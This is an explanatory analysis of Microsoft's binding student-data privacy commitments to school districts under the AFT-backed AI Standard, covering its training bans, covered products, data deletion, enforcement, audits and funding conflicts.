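The ban covers training any AI model on Covered Data, but only generative models on Telemetry Data. Microsoft could therefore train a non-generative model on telemetry, such as one that forecasts demand on its servers, and nobody is likely to object to that. A model that predicts which features bring students back would be more troubling, and whether Microsoft could build it would depend on how broadly a court read the ban on "behavioral inference".

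It is also unclear what counts as training. Suppose usage data shows that students tend to quit a study tool after its third question, and Microsoft rewrites the tool's standing instructions so that it asks fewer, without changing the model's weights. The Standard defines training to include any use of data to change a model's behavior, which would make the rewrite a forbidden use of telemetry. If "generative-model training" has its usual, narrower meaning, the rewrite is a permitted product improvement.

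### Can anyone identify students from the data?

Removing names often fails to hide who a record is about. Sparks gives an example involving three separate uploads to a school's AI tools:

1. A teacher uploads notes on the reading help she gives different groups, including one group with a type of dyslexia.
2. A student uploads an essay about a family fight on a vacation in Maine, and the writing shows signs of the same disability.
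3. Another teacher asks for help with a kind letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce right after a trip to Maine.

Even if none of the uploads contains the child's name, a person or AI model with access to all three might identify the student and work out the disability and the divorce. Sparks reports that recent studies found current models can often re-identify people in anonymized data by comparing background facts and writing style. She adds that no one has yet run such a study on student data, so the size of the risk in schools is unknown.

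The example strongly supports the Standard's decision to ban training on de-identified Covered Data. It is weaker evidence against the telemetry exception. Essays, lesson notes and prompts are all Covered Data, and it would be hard to describe their text as "technical and operational". A count of how many people opened a study tool in a day reveals far less than an essay about a divorce.

Telemetry can also identify people, particularly in small groups. Microsoft may keep it linked to a named district for the permitted purposes. In a district with forty students, a record that someone used a screen reader at eleven at night might identify a single child. Because someone could reasonably link that record to a student, it would not meet the definition of Telemetry Data, and Microsoft would have to treat it as Covered Data.

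That protection depends on Microsoft noticing the problem. The Standard doesn't name a method for testing whether data is de-identified, or require Microsoft to repeat the test as AI models get better at matching records. Data that nobody could reasonably trace in 2026 may be easy to trace in 2028. A published list of the telemetry Microsoft collects from schools would help, because outside researchers could then try to re-identify the data.

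### Which products are covered?

These rules apply only to Educational Products, not to general-purpose software, including anything for collaboration or "workplace-assistance". The Standard doesn't list the products that qualify. A form at the back has a space for the product's name, but the space is blank in the published copy, and the form applies only to the Academy's own use.

A district therefore has to compare the definition with Microsoft's descriptions of its products. Some cases are fairly easy:

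- Learning Zone, an app for making and running AI-generated lessons, very likely counts. Microsoft called it "purpose-built for educators", according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Launches AI Tools for Educators* (2025).
- Study and Learn very likely counts as well. Microsoft describes it as a learning-focused way of giving AI to students aged 13 and older.
- Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Outlook, Teams, PowerPoint and Excel, probably doesn't count. Microsoft introduced an academic version at $18 per user per month in December 2025, but a school price doesn't turn an office assistant into a product designed mainly for education.
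- Teams is a communication and collaboration product, so the ordinary version is excluded. AI features that Microsoft built into it specifically for teaching might still qualify, because the definition covers "services or features".

Microsoft (2026) announced in June that Learning Zone would give teachers a live view of student activity and that anyone with a Windows 11 device could try it during the following year. The Standard's definition requires people to sign in under an agreement between the school and the company, so even this app might fall outside the Standard's protections if a teacher tried it with a personal account.

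Copilot Chat is the most important product whose coverage is unclear. Microsoft says that millions of educators, staff and students aged 13 and over use it, and promotes it to schools as a way to personalize learning. THE Journal discusses Copilot Chat's controls in an article about the guide that Microsoft had to write about its Educational Products, which suggests that Microsoft may regard the school version as covered. But the guide may describe more than the contract requires, and it carries no warranty.

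On the definition's wording alone, however, Copilot Chat seems somewhat more likely to be excluded than covered. Microsoft offers it to ordinary workplaces, and a chatbot that answers questions on any subject looks like general-purpose software. Microsoft's licensing terms also put it under the same heading as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant. Still, neither reading is safe enough for a district to rely on.

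Study and Learn runs inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, and in some districts students can switch from it to the standard chatbot. If the Standard covers Study and Learn but not the chatbot, a student could lose its protections by switching, probably without knowing it. Limiting students to Study and Learn would avoid this. Microsoft offers that setting to encourage independent work, but it may also be the safest choice for privacy.

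School data in excluded products still has some protection. FERPA, COPPA and state privacy laws apply, as do the district's existing contract and Microsoft's general promise about training foundation models. THE Journal also reported in 2025 that Copilot Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot came with the data protection Microsoft provides to businesses. But a district would lack the permanent ban, which also covers de-identified data.

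Since the protections go into each district's own agreement, a district can ask Microsoft to name Copilot Chat there as a covered product. The Standard doesn't oblige Microsoft to agree, but if Microsoft refuses, the district will at least know not to assume that Copilot Chat is covered.

### Keeping, sharing and deleting data

Microsoft may keep Covered Data for as long as it needs the data to deliver the service, within limits the district sets. The district chooses how long Microsoft keeps prompts and answers. Microsoft must store Covered Data in North America or the European Union.

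Microsoft may share school data with another company or agency only to provide the service, obey the law or keep minors safe. It could therefore hand over a student's chats in response to a court order, or report a threat against a school. Principle 3 sets no detailed conditions on sharing data to keep minors safe, although the safety exception in Principle 1 has several.

When a district asks for deletion, Microsoft has up to 180 days to remove the data from its active systems. Backup copies have a 180-day limit too, but the Standard doesn't specify when that period begins. If it begins with the request, all the data would be gone within about six months, but if it begins only after Microsoft has cleared its active systems, backups could remain for almost a year.

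Microsoft may keep data beyond these periods if a law or legal hold requires it, or if it needs the data for an investigation or another purpose within the safety exception. On request, it must confirm in writing that it has finished deleting the rest. These deadlines don't apply to Telemetry Data.

The duty to delete continues for two years after the contract ends or until Microsoft has no Covered Data left, whichever is later. The rules conflict on whether Microsoft must report a breach in, for example, the third year after the contract ends. Under Principle 9, Microsoft must report breaches for as long as it or a subcontractor has the data. Under Principle 10, the duty ends after two years even if Microsoft still has some. The Standard's guiding rule, "When in doubt, protect the student", favors the longer duty, but a district would do better to write the longer duty into its contract.

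### Speaker Coach and children under 13

Microsoft obtained an exemption from Principle 2's list of prohibited practices for Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, two products that help students practice public speaking. The list includes collecting voice prints, inferring emotions, tracking behavior and building long-term profiles, which other products can do only with the district's written approval.

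Software can't coach a speaker without analyzing speech, and a progress report requires some record of earlier attempts. Microsoft says its speech coaching tools work only when a user starts a speaking activity, and process only the data needed for coaching, feedback and progress insights. It also says it doesn't use that data for monitoring or profiling.

But the exemption is wider than this explanation requires. It lifts every limit on the list, including the one on tracking a student's precise location, which has nothing to do with public speaking. A narrower exemption could have permitted voice analysis and progress records and kept the other limits. The training ban and the deletion rules still apply to both products.

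Under a rule in the same list, the district handles parental consent for children under 13 when Microsoft acts as a processor. In the Standard's checklist of legal assurances, Microsoft calls itself a "school-authorized service provider" and makes the school responsible for notifying parents as well.

The consent requirement is confusing because Principle 2 says districts "must obtain such consent", while Principle 5 says that offering the protections to a district creates no new obligation for it. The Standard is probably repeating a duty from Microsoft's existing contract terms, which the checklist cites. A district that opts in is therefore probably no worse off, but it must still obtain consent itself.

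The question of parental consent should seldom arise for Copilot, since Microsoft blocks it for accounts that a school has marked as under 13. The block works only if the school has recorded the child's age correctly. For other Educational Products that younger children use, a district has to decide whether it can consent on parents' behalf, as COPPA sometimes allows, or must ask each family. The Standard requires consent only where the law already does.

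## Can a school district enforce the promises?

A district that has opted in can enforce most of the Standard in court, and it can end its contract if Microsoft doesn't fix a serious violation. Proving a violation would be hard, because Microsoft holds most of the evidence about how it trains its models. A district that wins might not recover much money, since damages depend on what its own agreement allows. A district that hasn't opted in has no terms to enforce, and parents have no stated right to sue.

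### From request to remedy

Under the National Academy for AI Instruction's text, enforcement would go roughly like this:

1. The district asks Microsoft for the protections, which it can do at any time.
2. Microsoft adds the terms to the district's license, its data privacy agreement or an addendum. From then on they bind Microsoft as part of that contract.
3. If Microsoft breaks one of the terms, the district notifies the company, which gets a chance to fix the problem. Lawyers call this curing the breach.
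4. If Microsoft doesn't cure a material breach, meaning one serious enough to undermine the contract, the district can terminate.
5. The district can also seek damages, or any other remedy that its agreement or the law provides.

Microsoft must "work diligently" on a request, but it has no deadline for finishing. Microsoft made that promise to the Academy, so a district left waiting would probably have to ask the Academy to complain on its behalf.

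Districts don't get a fixed cure period either. A district's own agreement determines how long Microsoft has to fix a problem, and if the agreement is vague, the two sides could spend months arguing over how long Microsoft should have had. A district can avoid this by asking for a set number of days when it opts in. A separate rule, which covers only the Academy's remedies, gives Microsoft a period that is "reasonable under the circumstances", depending on how complex the problem is, how much risk it creates and how long a fix takes to build and test.

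Microsoft's fact sheet summarizes the rule as "fix violations, or AI use is paused or ended". But nothing in the Standard pauses a district's software automatically, so someone at the district has to act. The quickest step is to turn the AI product off, which a district can do without a lawyer, even if it only suspects a violation. Principle 4 requires Microsoft to let districts turn its AI products on or off, including by grade and age.

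### What could a district win?

Termination is a drastic remedy for a district that keeps its email and documents with Microsoft. The district's license determines whether it could drop only the AI product. The Standard gives districts that right only when they object to a new subcontractor that would handle their data and Microsoft can't resolve the objection.

Damages are less certain. The Standard sets no amount and doesn't override any limit in the district's agreement. Software licenses commonly cap what the vendor can owe, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year, and exclude indirect losses. Under such a cap, a district that pays $60,000 a year could recover no more than $60,000, even if its lawyers and letters to families cost twice as much. Some licenses lift the cap for breaches of confidentiality or data protection, so a district should check for both the cap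 and this exception before it counts on being paid.

Even without a cap, the district would have to prove a loss. It could add up the cost of an investigation, but if Microsoft trained a model on a ninth grader's prompts, the harm would be hard to express in dollars, and most of it would be to the student. A fixed payment for each violation would have solved this problem, but the Standard doesn't include one.

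An injunction, a court order to stop doing something, suits the training ban better. The Standard preserves a district's right to seek one before the cure period ends if that is reasonably necessary to prevent prohibited AI training or a serious threat to students' safety, though the judge would still want evidence.

### Did the protections start automatically?

Some of the September news coverage suggested that districts would get the protections without doing anything, which would make opting in pointless. Gioino reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the protections would take effect on 1 November for every district Microsoft works with, whether or not the district acted. Gecker also reported him as saying that they would apply to all schools with Microsoft contracts from that date.

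The Standard requires Microsoft to follow the ten principles for a customer "who has opted in". In its fact sheet, Microsoft promises to make the protections "available" from 1 November, when districts "can add them". According to Gioino's article, the Standard becomes legally enforceable once it is written into a district's agreement. In December, Justin Spelhaug of Microsoft told Keierleber that districts that adopt the terms can enforce them. A district should therefore assume that it has no rights under the Standard until the terms are in its contract.

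Both reports paraphrase Smith, so his exact words are unknown. He may have meant that the offer would open to everyone that day. Or he may have said that districts didn't have to renegotiate their contracts, which a listener could easily take to mean that they didn't have to do anything.

Microsoft may handle every school's data the same way, since running separate systems for the districts that opt in would be inconvenient. Other districts would then benefit too, but they couldn't use the Standard to hold Microsoft to that practice, and Microsoft could change it later. If Microsoft told all schools they were protected when they weren't, a regulator might treat the claim as deceptive, though a reporter's paraphrase would be weak evidence. Microsoft could clarify on its website which schools are protected.

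### What happens if Microsoft leaves?

The Standard's two-year term would end in September 2028 unless renewed. But under a later clause, the agreement continues for the term in "the applicable service agreement", so the end date is unclear. Either way, Microsoft can leave on 60 days' notice without giving a reason.

If Microsoft's contract with the Academy ended, a district that hadn't yet opted in would lose the guaranteed offer, but one that had should keep its protections until its own contract ends, because ending one contract doesn't normally change another. The Standard states this explicitly for when the Academy expels Microsoft, but not for when Microsoft leaves by choice or the two years run out.

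The wording of the district's addendum could therefore matter. If it sets out the protections in full, Microsoft's departure should make no difference until the contract comes up for renewal. If it only promises that Microsoft will "comply with the Standard", the company might leave and then argue that there is no longer a Standard to comply with. That argument would probably fail, but a district can rule it out by copying the Standard's text into the addendum.

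Some duties continue after the contract ends. The bans on selling Covered Data and training on it are permanent. The duties to delete data and report breaches also outlast the contract, though Principles 9 and 10 are inconsistent about how long breach reporting lasts. Microsoft must also let the district export its data for free for at least 30 days before deleting it.

A permanent ban isn't much easier to enforce than a temporary one. A district that left Microsoft years ago has no contract to terminate, so it would have to go to court, probably without access to the administrative tools that would let it see the data.

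### What can parents enforce?

Parents can't enforce the guide, because under Principle 7 no third party may rely on or enforce the section that requires it. If the guide said a feature was off by default when it was on, neither a parent who had relied on the guide nor the district would have a claim under the Standard. Only the Academy could act, through the notice and cure procedure it agreed on with Microsoft.

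The same restriction applies to the independent study of how AI products perform for different groups of students. If Microsoft failed to pay for it, only the Academy or the AFT could pursue the matter.

The Standard leaves rights under other laws intact, so these clauses wouldn't stop a state attorney general from acting if a false claim in the guide broke consumer-protection law.

A district can, by contrast, enforce the data protections once they are in its contract. But the Standard doesn't mention any right for parents to do so. A parent could argue that the contract exists for her child's benefit, but courts usually want clear evidence that the parties meant to let outsiders sue. The main federal laws don't give parents a right to sue. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that individuals can't sue to enforce FERPA's privacy rules, and COPPA leaves enforcement to the FTC and the states.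 For most parents, the realistic options are to press the district to act or to complain to a regulator.

A parent might also sue the district. Microsoft agreed to defend the Academy and the AFT if a district or a user sues them over a Microsoft educational AI product, and to pay any damages a court awards. The Standard contains no such promise to districts, so a school board would have to look for one in its own license.

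### A suspected case of training

Suppose a district of 4,000 students opted in during November 2026. The following April, a teacher asks Study and Learn, Microsoft's study mode for students, for a sample story. It writes about a lighthouse keeper who collects broken umbrellas, and the story closely resembles one a student typed into the tool in October. The teacher suspects that Microsoft trained a model on the student's prompt.

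The ban would apply. Study and Learn is very likely a covered product, a student's prompt is Covered Data, and the ban extends to data Microsoft collected before the district opted in. If the student had used ordinary Copilot Chat, the parties might first have to argue whether the Standard covered it.

The district should then look for simpler explanations. The software might have found the story in a shared folder or a memory file, or both versions might come from a published book. Models also tend to memorize text that appears many times in their training data, so it would be surprising if one reproduced a single student's story. The more serious problem is that Microsoft could train on thousands of prompts without any of them reappearing, so no teacher would have a reason to be suspicious.

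Next, the district needs to get records quickly. Microsoft must log access to Covered Data but needs to keep the logs for only 180 days, so the October entries could be deleted in April. The published text gives the Academy the right to search those logs, and a district would need an equivalent right in its own terms. Under Principle 3, the district can find out what kinds of data Microsoft processes, how long it keeps them and which subcontractors are involved. That might narrow the search, but it wouldn't show what data went into a training run.

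Microsoft might not have to report its own misuse of data it already held. The 72-hour rule covers unauthorized access to data and its disclosure, alteration or destruction, and Microsoft could argue that such misuse is none of these. The district could reply that employees who opened the prompts for a forbidden purpose had no authority to do so.

What happens next would depend on Microsoft's answer to the district's complaint:

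- If Microsoft says that it used the prompt to improve a safety tool, it has to prove that it met every condition of the safety exception, although it can withhold some of its records on grounds of confidentiality, security or legal privilege.
- If Microsoft denies using the prompt for training at all, the district would probably have to prove that it did. The rule that puts the burden on Microsoft covers only data it processes under the safety exception.

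To disprove a flat denial, the district might have to sue and ask the court to order Microsoft to hand over internal documents. Few districts of 4,000 students would do that over a story about umbrellas. It would be cheaper for the district to ask the Academy to request Microsoft's yearly statement, in which a senior officer has to confirm that the company did no forbidden training. An officer who wasn't sure would have a strong reason to find out before signing.

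Suppose the documents show Microsoft did train on the prompt. Deleting the stored copy wouldn't undo the effect on the model, and the Standard doesn't specify what would. Microsoft might offer to block similar outputs, while the district might demand that it retrain or withdraw the model, as the FTC required of Edmodo. If Microsoft didn't cure the breach, the district could terminate and claim its costs, subject to any cap.

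The Academy could expel Microsoft from the Standard, but only after talks between senior representatives, and not while Microsoft was working diligently on a fix. Microsoft would then have to note its expulsion on its public trust page and include any statement from the Academy or the AFT. That publicity would probably worry Microsoft more than one small district's claim for damages.

### Should schools have to enforce it?

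Josh Golin of Fairplay wants regulators to enforce the promises because he thinks schools are in no position to. The umbrella case supports his view, since even a district with good terms and an alert teacher would struggle to find out what had happened.

Most districts also rely on standard purchasing processes that rarely require a structured review of training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*. A district that didn't ask about training before it signed is unlikely to notice a violation afterward. Golin told Gecker that schools use thousands of AI-driven products from smaller companies, and a typical district couldn't investigate all of its vendors even if each one signed the same contract.

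Smith says the agreement was built to be enforced. He told Sparks that the agreement needed to "have teeth", including audits and legal enforcement. Outside audits may well catch weak security that a district would miss. But legal enforcement still falls mostly to districts, so Smith's answer doesn't resolve Golin's objection.

Randi Weingarten makes a more practical case for the contract. "Anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list," she said in a statement that Sparks quotes. She told Gioino that the union had acted because no one else, "including the federal government", had stepped up. She has a point about Congress. Gioino notes that the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give online platforms a broader duty to protect minors, passed the Senate in 2024 but has stalled since its reintroduction in 2025. Meanwhile, schools were buying AI, and even a contract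 that is hard to enforce is better for a district than a voluntary pledge it can't enforce at all.

Weingarten doesn't regard the contract as a substitute for legislation. When Anthropic adopted the Standard in November, she said she hoped the safeguards would one day be "embedded in law" (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*). She and Golin therefore disagree mainly about how much good the contract does until such a law exists.

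Elizabeth Laird is right that a common standard helps districts with little bargaining power to get better terms. Michael Mulgrew, the New York union leader, told Gioino that the agreement "starts to level the playing field". A common standard could also make enforcement a little easier. If hundreds of districts had the same clause, they could share the cost of a lawsuit, and a ruling for one would help the others. That advantage shrinks if each district's version is worded differently, which the Standard allows, and it doesn't help students in districts that never opt in.

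A law enforced by attorneys general would fix more of these problems. An attorney general can usually demand documents before filing a lawsuit, which a school district can't, and can act for every student in the state. But a law wouldn't guarantee a quick answer, since the attorneys general in the Illuminate case took almost four years. It would also do little in a state whose attorney general had other priorities.

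A private right of action would let parents sue without waiting for an official. But a parent would have even less access to Microsoft's records than a district does, and one child's provable loss would rarely cover a lawyer's fee. The right would be useful mainly if the law also set a fixed payment for each violation and let families sue as a group. Companies would object that this invites weak lawsuits over technical mistakes, but a legislature could reduce that risk by limiting the payments to serious violations.

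Golin's case for enforcement by attorneys general is therefore stronger than his case for private lawsuits. Neither argument is a reason for a district to refuse the contract, because a law could make the Standard's protections a minimum for every vendor and still let districts enforce their own agreements.

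## Who checks that Microsoft complies?

No outside body is responsible for checking whether Microsoft keeps all ten commitments. Auditors examine its security and data handling, and an outside firm tries to break into its systems every year. But the main regular evidence that Microsoft follows the ban on training AI with students' work is its own statement to the Academy, and more than half of the Academy's founding money comes from Microsoft.

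### What the "third-party audits" are

The Standard's section on third-party audits requires certifications, in which an outside auditor confirms that a company meets a general industry standard. The Standard does not require an auditor to test Microsoft against each of the ten principles. Gecker reported in September that the AFT said the agreement required third-party audits for compliance, which suggests such a test. In its fact sheet, Microsoft more accurately describes the requirement as a duty to maintain certifications.

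The Standard names five. In a checklist at the back, Microsoft recorded where it stood on each:

| Certification | What the outsider examines | Microsoft's recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether security controls, such as limits on staff access, worked over a period of months | Microsoft 365 renewed on 30 September 2025, with a "bridge letter" through August 2026 |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a system for finding and managing security risks | Microsoft 365 certified until 28 July 2027 |
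| ISO 27701 | Whether it has a similar system for personal data | Microsoft 365 certified until 28 July 2027 |
| ISO 42001 | Whether it has a system for managing the risks of AI | Not completed; target date 31 December 2027 |
| FedRAMP Moderate | Whether a cloud service meets federal security rules for moderately sensitive data | Not available for Microsoft's education products |

SOC 2 is the most concrete of these for a school. An accounting firm might take a sample of employees who left during the year and check whether the company closed their accounts on time. Illuminate Education failed to do this. But the company describes its own controls and decides whether the auditor examines anything beyond security, such as privacy.

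The ISO certifications are mostly about management. An auditor checks whether the company has identified its risks, put someone in charge of them and reviewed the results. For ISO 42001, that includes whether it has assessed how an AI system might harm people. The auditor wouldn't normally test a study chatbot by posing as a depressed 13-year-old.

None of the five certificates tests whether a tool is safe for a child. A company could hold all five and its chatbot could still give a teenager dangerous advice about dieting. The Standard requires Microsoft to evaluate its safeguards for self-harm, suicide, sexual content, abuse and violence, but Microsoft does the evaluating and the Standard sets no pass mark. Microsoft must publish its products' known limitations and failure modes, but not the test results.

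### The gaps in Microsoft's record

ISO 42001 is the only certification on the list that deals specifically with AI, and it is the one Microsoft still has to earn for its Educational Products. The Standard allows this if the company is actively pursuing the certification and names a target date. Microsoft's target date is nearly sixteen months after the company signed, leaving about eight months of the two-year term. There is no specific penalty for missing the date.

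The SOC 2 entry has a smaller gap. Microsoft's bridge letter, its own assurance that its controls haven't changed significantly since the last audit, ran through August 2026, but the company signed the Standard on 7 September. The gap is probably a matter of timing, since auditors take weeks to finish a report and the yearly renewal was due around the end of that month. A district can check by asking for the current report.

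The missing FedRAMP authorization matters less, because ordinary school districts rarely need it. FedRAMP covers cloud services that federal agencies use, and the Standard requires authorization only when a particular customer or use calls for it. Schools run by the Defense Department might need it.

The current certificate entries all name Microsoft 365, the office suite, and not the education tools. Study and Learn runs inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, so the audits may well cover it. Learning Zone is a separate Windows app, so its coverage is less clear. Each certificate comes with a statement of which systems the auditor examined, and a district should check whether it includes the product it is buying.

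### Outside evidence and Microsoft's own word

Certifiers and break-in testers work for outside firms, although companies normally pay for both. Microsoft produces most of the other evidence itself:

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Certifications | Outside auditors | The public sees a list and audit summaries; the Academy can request full reports |
| Yearly break-in test | An outside security firm | The Academy gets a summary within 30 days and can request the results in confidence |
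| Trust page | Microsoft | The public |
| Explanations of how the products work, their training data and their known failures | Microsoft | The public |
| Privacy impact assessments | Microsoft | Available on request, in confidence |
| Yearly statement on training | A senior Microsoft officer | The Academy, on request |

Microsoft must update its public trust page at least every quarter. The page has to list certifications, audit summaries, and known security incidents that affected education customers. A parent could learn about a hack there, but perhaps not about a forbidden training run, because Microsoft might not classify that as a security incident.

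Microsoft must complete a privacy impact assessment before it activates a new feature that is likely to raise the risk to students, for example by collecting a new kind of data. It follows its own standard practices for the assessment, and no outsider has to approve the result. The Standard doesn't make the Academy the only party that can request these documents, so a district that has opted in should be able to request them too.

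In the yearly statement, a senior officer confirms that Microsoft did no forbidden training, which is the promise hardest to check from outside. The Standard's heading is "Annual Confirmation Required", but the text beneath it begins "Upon request", so Microsoft doesn't have to write a statement unless the Academy asks. The Academy will probably ask, because its own checklist includes reviewing the statement every year. The first statement to cover a full year under the Standard can't arrive before September 2027.

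Nobody outside Microsoft has to verify the statement, and neither side has to publish it. The Academy can search the logs of who opened Covered Data, and Microsoft must keep records of how it uses the safety exception. But the Standard gives the Academy no general right to have an auditor inspect Microsoft's training systems.

An outside check would be feasible. Companies usually record which datasets go into a training run, so an auditor with access could look for any that came from school accounts. An accounting firm can also add criteria to a SOC 2 examination, and the training ban would be a sensible one to add. An outside check might not catch an employee determined to hide something, but it would give parents better evidence than an officer's signature.

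### The equity and accessibility study

Within 12 months of signing, Microsoft must fund a peer-reviewed study of how AI products used in schools perform for different groups of students. Researchers might test whether a tutoring tool gives weaker feedback to students still learning English, or whether a blind student can use it with a screen reader.

The study has the strongest guarantees of independence in the Standard. The Academy or an independent academic institution chooses the researchers, who control the questions, methods, conclusions and decision to publish. Microsoft's scientists may advise the researchers, but the company may not select or remove them, edit their findings or delay publication.

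The study's weak points are money, time and data. The Standard sets no minimum budget. The 12-month deadline appears to apply to the funding, not the finished study, so with peer review the results might not appear until late in the two-year term. The clause doesn't authorize Microsoft to use Covered Data for the study, but researchers may use public datasets, properly authorized studies, privacy-protected totals or synthetic data. This restriction protects students, but researchers may have to imitate children's prompts when they would learn more from real ones.

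Only the Academy or the AFT can enforce this commitment. If Microsoft didn't pay, a disability group with an interest in the results could do nothing but complain.

### Can the Academy oversee a company that funds it?

The Academy opened as a training project that aimed to support 400,000 educators. In July, Klein (2025) reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI* that three companies had pledged $23 million over five years to start it. Microsoft's share is $12.5 million and Anthropic's is $500,000, according to Gecker (2025) in *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training*. OpenAI pledged the other $10 million, including $2 million in in-kind support such as engineering help and computing access. The AFT called Microsoft the "lead partner" in its launch announcement.

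Under the Standard, the Academy is also supposed to check that Microsoft complies. It can request the audit reports and the yearly statement, help choose the researchers for the equity study and, as a last resort, revoke Microsoft's participation. Over the same period, Microsoft is giving the Academy an average of $2.5 million a year. The AFT (2026) announced that Anthropic signed its own binding agreement in November, which puts it in the same position.

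The most direct attack on this arrangement came from the left. The World Socialist Web Site objected in *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) that the union had signed with a company that "bankrolls" the union's academy, and that no educators in the union had voted on the deal. The site is partisan and deeply hostile to union leaders, but the funding is not in dispute.

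The article goes too far when it accuses the union of agreeing to police its own members for Microsoft. The Standard does phrase several bans, such as the one on automated grading without human review, as things the Academy will teach educators not to do. But the same principle also binds Microsoft, because it forbids covered AI systems from making decisions for teachers and students without allowing for meaningful human review.

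Other critics had worried about the companies' funding before the Standard existed. Route Fifty's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech’s bottom line?* (2025) quotes the education technology critic Audrey Watters, who called the project "not so much an 'academy' as a storefront". Matt Miller, a Spanish teacher who writes books on classroom technology, said that money means influence and asked whether the courses would become tutorials for the sponsors' products. Amelia Vance was more positive, telling Klein that the companies' funding meant more than the White House pledge because it came with a clear dollar amount.

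The union responds that it needed the money and kept control. The AFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* describes the partnerships as "strategic necessity, not blind trust" and says that the union endorses no company. AFT president Randi Weingarten told Gecker that nobody else was helping and that the union had approached the companies, not the other way around. Educators design and lead the courses, which use several companies' tools, and the union owns the materials. Rob Weil, an AFT research and policy director, told the education news site The 74 that the work "can't be about product selling", in an article that Route Fifty republished.

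These are reasonable answers to Miller's worry about the courses, but they are much weaker evidence that the Academy would investigate its largest funder. A teacher can notice a sales pitch in a workshop, but outsiders can't see whether the Academy requested a document or stopped pursuing a complaint.

The union's recent behavior is better evidence of its independence. In May 2026, less than a year after accepting the money, Weingarten called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools. Education Week described this as a push "to close classroom doors to much student AI use". The union has therefore opposed its sponsors on policy despite the funding, though accusing Microsoft of breaking a contract would be a more direct confrontation.

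The Academy also has a non-financial reason to go easy on Microsoft. Weingarten said at the briefing Sparks covered that she wants the Standard to become the industry norm. Expelling the first company to sign would embarrass the Academy and might deter others from signing. The union would still be judging the success of its own project even if it returned all the money.

Moving the job to the National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' union, wouldn't remove the conflict either. The union has accepted a $325,000 Microsoft grant for its own AI courses, Gecker reported.

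The Academy may still oversee Microsoft well. Companies also pay their own auditors, many of whom do honest work. But accounting firms have professional rules on independence and usually many other clients, while three AI companies provided the Academy's founding budget. The Academy could answer much of the criticism by publishing Microsoft's yearly statement and asking a body with no industry money to review the evidence.

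### A regulator or an independent tester

In 2025, Vance wanted federal checks on companies' claims. The FTC could do these checks and, unlike the Academy, it doesn't depend on Microsoft for money.

A regulator like the FTC checks whether a company's claims are true, but a chatbot could be bad for children even if no one made a false claim about it. The FTC also tends to act late, as it did in the Illuminate case. Publishing the yearly statement would help here too, because a regulator can more easily discover and act on a false promise made in public than one made in a private letter to the Academy.

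The Federation of American Scientists proposes that states require checks before schools buy a product. For a high-risk product, a district would have to publish an impact assessment that included independent testing, error rates and, where feasible, results for different groups of students. Parents would get a summary of two or three pages, and regulators could see the technical details. Districts would also have to record whether a product was safe or too dangerous for schools, a question that no certification in the Standard addresses.

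Under the proposal, states would arrange independent evaluations, for instance by public universities, and evaluators would have to disclose any financial interest in the product's sale. Districts would report on the product every year, and its authorization would expire after three years unless the evidence justified renewal. A SOC 2 report would count as evidence about cybersecurity, but accuracy and bias would need separate testing.

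These rules might not cover a study chatbot. The proposal's high-risk uses are mainly surveillance and decisions about discipline, placement and grades. A study chatbot might count only if it processed highly sensitive data, such as information about a disability. Students do type such information into chatbots, but a state that wanted to cover these tools would do better to name them in the rules.

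Testing would also cost money, and software changes quickly. A university's test results from March might not apply to the same chatbot in September, so it would need to repeat at least the most important safety tests after major updates. Large districts can do some checking themselves, and New York City and Los Angeles plan to audit their technology contracts, but a district of 4,000 students can't run a testing laboratory.

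Parents would learn more about whether a product is safe from state testing than from the FTC, because someone would try the product out. Testing would do little to enforce the training ban, since a tester who only talks to a chatbot can't reliably tell what Microsoft trained it on. Enforcing the ban would require a state official with the power to demand Microsoft's records.

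## Do privacy and safety rules answer the worry about learning?

Microsoft's commitments address part of the worry about students' well-being but very little of the worry about learning. The Standard restricts some features that could harm students, but it doesn't require Microsoft to show that its AI helps anyone learn. The critics are right about that gap, although Josh Golin of Fairplay overstated the case when he said there was no evidence that AI products teach children effectively. Some studies have found gains among older children and teenagers, while others have found none, and there is almost no good research on elementary schools.

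### The objection and Microsoft's reply

Golin complained that the deal "elides" the question of whether schools should use student-facing AI at all, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*. Kelly Clancy, the New York parent, objected that the Standard does too little about learning and well-being. Her son's experience shows why data rules can't resolve that concern. If a fourth grader learns less from AI reading assessments than he did from books, keeping his answers private won't help him learn more.

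Justin Spelhaug of Microsoft accepts some of this. He told Keierleber that AI can hinder students' progress when schools use it "in a casual way", without teacher oversight. But he thinks it becomes valuable when it helps students explore their learning materials and put them in context. He also said neither students' learning nor their well-being should suffer for the sake of innovation.

The distinction is sensible, but no clause in the Standard requires a teacher to supervise students who use Microsoft's AI. Microsoft could hardly promise that, since it doesn't run classrooms. But if the benefit depends on teachers, parents need a commitment from the school as well as from Microsoft.

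### What the safety rules cover

The ban on companion-style features covers simulated friendship and any feature that Microsoft designs to encourage students to disclose sensitive information. A study tool can still praise a correct answer, but a chatbot persona that told a 14-year-old it had missed her over the weekend would very likely break the rule.

When Microsoft evaluates its safeguards for self-harm and other high-risk topics, it must also evaluate its crisis protocols. If a student mentioned suicide, a protocol might display a helpline number and alert an adult at the school. The Standard leaves the details to Microsoft. The Academy has to review these protocols before it uses a product itself and every year after that, but the Standard doesn't provide for a similar review for districts.

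The limits on AI agents come closest to protecting learning, because an agent could write a student's homework and hand it in. Districts can switch agents off for students, but features that detect bullying or self-harm may stay on by default. These features need human review or district-approved controls before they take any step with outside consequences, such as calling the police.

Microsoft's most direct answer to the worry about learning is Study and Learn, Copilot's study mode. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Intros New AI-Powered Teaching and Learning Tools* (2025) reports that students can use it to make practice exercises, flashcards and quizzes. THE Journal reported that administrators can confine students to this mode. But the Standard doesn't mention it, so a district that opts in could still leave the general chatbot open to students aged 13 and over.

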